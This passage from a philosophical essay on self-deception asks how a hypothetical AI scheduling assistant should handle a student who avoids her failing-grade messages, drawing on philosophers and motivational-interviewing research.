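which makes x equal to 78. A student who thinks that she is passing comfortably may aim for 60 and study accordingly, and she would fail the course with 52.8. Two extra sessions may not be nearly enough, and meanwhile the tutoring group fills up on Wednesday. Marcia Baron, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, worries that self-deception reduces autonomy in just this way, because it leaves people to make decisions with inadequate information. An assistant that steers Ellen toward the right subject without telling her the number leaves her in the same position.

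The plan also raises a problem of honesty. The exam does count for a lot, but the assistant added the sessions because it had read the teacher's message. If Ellen asks why there is so much biology in her week, it has to give the real reason or mislead her. The plan is paternalistic too, meaning that it influences her choices for her own good without her agreement. The paternalism is mild, since she can delete the sessions, but hiding the reason makes it worse. She cannot judge the assistant's advice without knowing what it is based on.

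### Putting the conflict to Ellen

Under the remaining policy, the assistant gives Ellen the facts and leaves the decision to her. It hides nothing, and it does not have to know why she left the message unopened. It treats her mind and her week as her own, as it should on McGeer's account of authority.

Borman argues that the charge that someone is deceiving herself is "proleptic", which means that the speaker treats something he hopes to bring about as if it were already so. The charge proves true when she comes to accept it as her own and changes in doing so. A friend who tells Ellen that she has been running away from biology is proved right if she thinks it over and agrees. Tumulty makes the related point that ascribing an attitude to someone can help to shape it.

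Under this test, Ellen might agree to a false charge because the speaker is persuasive or because she wants the conversation to end. She might also never accept a true one. Her agreement is therefore good evidence but not proof, and an assistant that argued well would need to be especially careful not to treat it as proof.

The assistant has too little evidence to tell Ellen, "You're in denial about biology." It can instead say, "You haven't opened this message, and it needs an answer by Wednesday." She can check both facts, and this wording leaves room for an innocent explanation, such as that she has already spoken to her teacher.

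Ellen may still find the question hard to bear. According to Herbert Fingarette, whose theory the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, a self-deceiver refuses to "spell out" to herself part of how she is engaged in the world because it threatens her picture of herself. To keep this up, she must also avoid spelling out the refusal itself. The assistant's question spells out a little of what she has been avoiding, so on Fingarette's theory we should expect her to brush it off.

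Suppose she answers, "Leave it." She now knows there is a message with a deadline and that she has chosen not to read it. She is closer to Burke, who knows he would rather not find out what his symptoms mean, than to the Ellen who says she has no need to look. Her choice is worse for her biology grade than opening the message, but it is more clearly her own. Asking again every hour would be nagging, but the assistant could reasonably remind her once more before the deadline and then stop.

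The assistant could also ask Ellen in the first week of term, when she has no marks to dread, whether she wants it to read out any message about her grades that she leaves unopened for three days. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rorty and Galeotti suggest that we guard against self-deception by finding people who will hold us to account and authorizing those people to referee our beliefs.

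Ellen's answer would also affect her responsibility later. Nelkin discusses a "tracing" account of negligence, on which a person can be responsible for a self-deceptive belief even if she is now quite unaware of her bias. She is responsible if she earlier knew of the risk and could have put obstacles in the way but chose not to. When the assistant asks its question, Ellen knows of the risk and can make that choice.

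Even with an advance agreement, the assistant has to choose between Ellen's earlier and later wishes if she says yes in September and "please don't" in November. It would be safest to let her cancel the agreement but ask her to do so explicitly, so that she at least notices she is giving up something she wanted.

### What happens when helpers confront people

The best-known evidence on raising unwelcome subjects comes from the treatment of problem drinking. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), Miller, Benefield and Tonigan offered a "motivational checkup" of two sessions to 18 women and 24 men with drinking problems. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

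- an immediate checkup with a directive and confrontational counselor
- an immediate checkup with a client-centered counselor, who follows the client's own concerns
- a waiting list, with the checkup later

Overall, drinking fell by 57 percent within six weeks, and the reduction lasted for a year. People who had the checkup right away reduced their drinking significantly compared with those on the waiting list. The two styles of counseling did not differ in overall effect on drinking, but clients resisted the confrontational style significantly more, and those who resisted more did worse a year later. Confrontation by therapists was especially predictive. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking at one year, with a correlation of 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

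The correlation of 0.65 means that confrontation accounts statistically for about 42 percent of the variation in drinking, but it doesn't establish that confrontation caused the drinking. Miller and colleagues randomly assigned clients to a style of counseling, not to an amount of confrontation. A therapist may confront a client more because the client is drinking heavily or denies having a problem, and such a client might do badly with any therapist. Comparing the randomly assigned styles gives better evidence about causes. That comparison shows that the confrontational style provoked more resistance, but not that it led to more drinking. With only 42 people in three groups, the trial could also have missed a real difference between the styles.

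*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which Miller trained nine counselors in empathy and in behavior therapy for problem drinking. Three supervisors observed the counselors and ranked them by how much empathic understanding they showed. Empathy predicted two thirds of the variation in how much clients were drinking six months later, a correlation of 0.82. The correlation is very strong, but with only nine counselors, one or two unusual ones could have changed it a good deal. It also doesn't show that empathy reduced drinking, since counselors may find it easier to show understanding to clients who are already improving.

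Findings like these helped give rise to motivational interviewing, a counseling method that Miller first described in 1983. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT* rates the research support for the method, alone or combined with other treatments, as strong for people who misuse more than one substance. The method normally takes one to four sessions and is meant particularly for clients who are reluctant, ambivalent or defensive about changing.

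Several of its techniques would suit an assistant that wanted to put the conflict to Ellen. NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, an entry in an American registry of treatment programs, lists these among others:

- asking open-ended questions about the client's own reasons for change
- asking permission before giving information or advice
- helping the client to recognize the gap between what she is doing and what she wants from life
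- responding to resistance without direct confrontation, and treating it as a signal to adjust the approach

An assistant following this list would first ask Ellen whether she wanted to hear what her teacher had written. If she agreed, it would tell her the average gently but plainly. It might then ask how the number fits with her plan to take advanced biology. If she grew irritated, it might ask what she would find useful or leave the subject for a day, but it would not repeat the facts more firmly.

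The comparison with counseling is imperfect. The Society of Clinical Psychology describes the method as aimed strategically at a particular change, so a counselor who uses it is not neutral. But problem drinkers who accept a checkup at least know that drinking will be the subject, whereas Ellen asked for a weekly plan. The assistant therefore has less license than a counselor to pursue the matter, and more reason to ask permission first. Nor are all problem drinkers self-deceived, since many know how much they drink and are torn about stopping. These studies also concern human counselors. Ellen might resist a program less because it cannot look disappointed in her, or she might find it easier to ignore.

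### When to leave a comforting belief alone

Some philosophers think a helper should sometimes not bring up a person's self-deception, because self-deception can protect people from truths that would make their lives unlivable. Mike Martin calls this the "vital lie tradition", and Rorty belongs to it.

MacKenzie's hardest case is a woman with late-stage cancer who has persuaded herself that her illness is not terminal. People respond to such a patient with sympathy, and MacKenzie agrees that her well-being may justify the self-deception, but still thinks that the patient loses something. The patient deceives herself about dying because she cares so much about living, yet her belief may take away her last chance to give her time to the people and projects that made her life matter. A helper who accepts both points has a reason to let the patient decide how much to hear. If the patient asked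 an assistant to explain her scan, it could first ask whether she wanted the general picture, the details or only the next step.

Julie Kirsch defends a broader permission. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks we have to consider what the self-deceiver values and how she came to deceive herself. If someone did it deliberately to escape crippling anxiety, and cares more about her own happiness than about the truth, her self-deception might express her autonomy rather than reduce it. Baron replies in effect that self-deception gradually damages the processes by which people form beliefs, so that they lose control over where it stops. Rorty, who thinks self-deception is often useful, also worries that it tends to spread.

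MacKenzie would concede less to Kirsch. She argues that people owe it to themselves to take their values seriously, and that they fail to do so when they deceive themselves about something they value. This holds even if nobody else suffers, as with Florence Foster Jenkins, and even if the result is good. She considers a new comedian who badly overrates her act and needs that confidence to get on stage. The early shows may be a necessary step toward good ones, but they are still bad comedy, which is what the comedian least wants to produce.

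However, a duty that people owe to themselves does not automatically give others a right to enforce it. I may owe it to myself to practice the piano, but that doesn't entitle my neighbor to make me do it. MacKenzie says that we have a reason to take other people's projects seriously simply because they are theirs. This supports helping the comedian become funny, but not telling her, as she walks toward the microphone, that her jokes are poor. If she had asked an assistant for comments, it could give them honestly the week before or the day after.

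Nelkin's work offers a way to compare such cases, although she asks when self-deceivers are to blame, not what their helpers should do. She thinks we should consider in each case what is at stake for other people, what the person herself would suffer by facing the truth, and how hard it would be for her to avoid or escape the self-deception. For example, a husband who could not go on living if he admitted that his wife was unfaithful differs from one who would only be embarrassed.

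The same factors seem relevant to a helper. Nelkin's example of high stakes is a parent who deceives herself into believing that her grown child is not abusing his own children. She does not report him, and the grandchildren remain in danger. If she asked an assistant to help her write a reassuring letter to a worried teacher, her authority over her own mind would not settle what the assistant should do, because protecting her comfort would endanger other people. The assistant would have reason to speak plainly without waiting for permission, and to refuse to write the letter.

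Ellen's case is very different from the dying patient's and the grandmother's. Little is at stake for anyone else. Facing the truth would cause her some dread and embarrassment, but unlike the patient, she still has time to do something about it. By Martin's own principle, that self-deception is wrong in proportion to the immorality it leads to, she would hardly be to blame. If there is a reason to tell her, it is that she wants to pass, not that she is doing anything wrong.

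### How much depends on what Ellen believes

If Ellen simply believes that she is doing well, the teacher's message will be news to her. The assistant can tell her what she has missed and need not soften it because of her confidence. If her belief comes from a motivated bias, as Mele thinks, she may still dismiss the news, perhaps by saying that the average must leave out her lab reports. The assistant could then offer to ask her teacher whether it does, which would test the excuse without an argument about her motives.

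If she knows that she is failing, she learns nothing new from the average, and hearing it again would only hurt. She is then what Lynch calls an escapist. She lacks a bearable way to act on what she knows. The assistant could draft a two-line reply accepting the place in the tutoring group, and she could send it without opening the message.

If she is in between, what she agrees to depends largely on when she is asked. Chan and Rowbottom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, describe a husband whose confidence in his wife drops sharply when he meets threatening evidence. His despair reminds him how much he wants her to be faithful, so he turns his attention to signs of her love, and his confidence rises above what the evidence warrants. If Ellen's confidence moves in the same way, she may agree on Monday night to join the tutoring group and see no need for it on Tuesday. The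 assistant should therefore offer her something she can finish on Monday, such as sending the reply.

These differences affect what the assistant should do next, but they need not affect whether it mentions the message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining the group in time is worth 100 to Ellen. If she believes that she is passing, a mention has an 80 percent chance of leading her to join and distresses her by 10, so it is worth 80 − 10 = 70. If she knows that she is failing, the chance is 30 percent and the distress is 20, so it is worth 30 − 20 = 10. If she is in between, the chance is 40 percent and the distress is 20, so it is worth 40 − 20 = 20. The assistant should therefore mention the message whichever is true. If the distress in the last two cases were 50, the mention would be worth −20 or −10 there but still 70 in the first, so the assistant would have to find out what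 she believes before it spoke.

Many of the disputes between philosophers would make no difference to the assistant. Audi's account and Funkhouser's 2005 account, for example, differ about what a self-deceiver believes, but on both accounts she is not lying, she avoids the evidence, and she will probably deny that anything is wrong. An assistant could not tell from Ellen's email which account fits her, and would have no reason to treat her differently if it could.

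The dispute over whether self-deception is intentional matters more. If Ellen set out to keep her confidence for her own good, as Talbott's account allows, then Kirsch's argument applies to her, and the assistant has some reason to respect her choice. If a wish biased her without any such plan, as Mele thinks, she never chose to be misinformed. On Pears's account, a sub-system of her mind intended the deception, but the conscious Ellen who instructs the assistant did not.

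The accounts also bear on how the assistant should answer if Ellen asks whether she is fooling herself. On Mele's account, there is a fact about what she believes and what caused the belief, but the assistant may not know it. It could truthfully say that it can't tell, and that she has opened every message from her teacher except the ones about her grades. If Schwitzgebel is right, it might have to add that she partly believes what she says about biology and partly doesn't.
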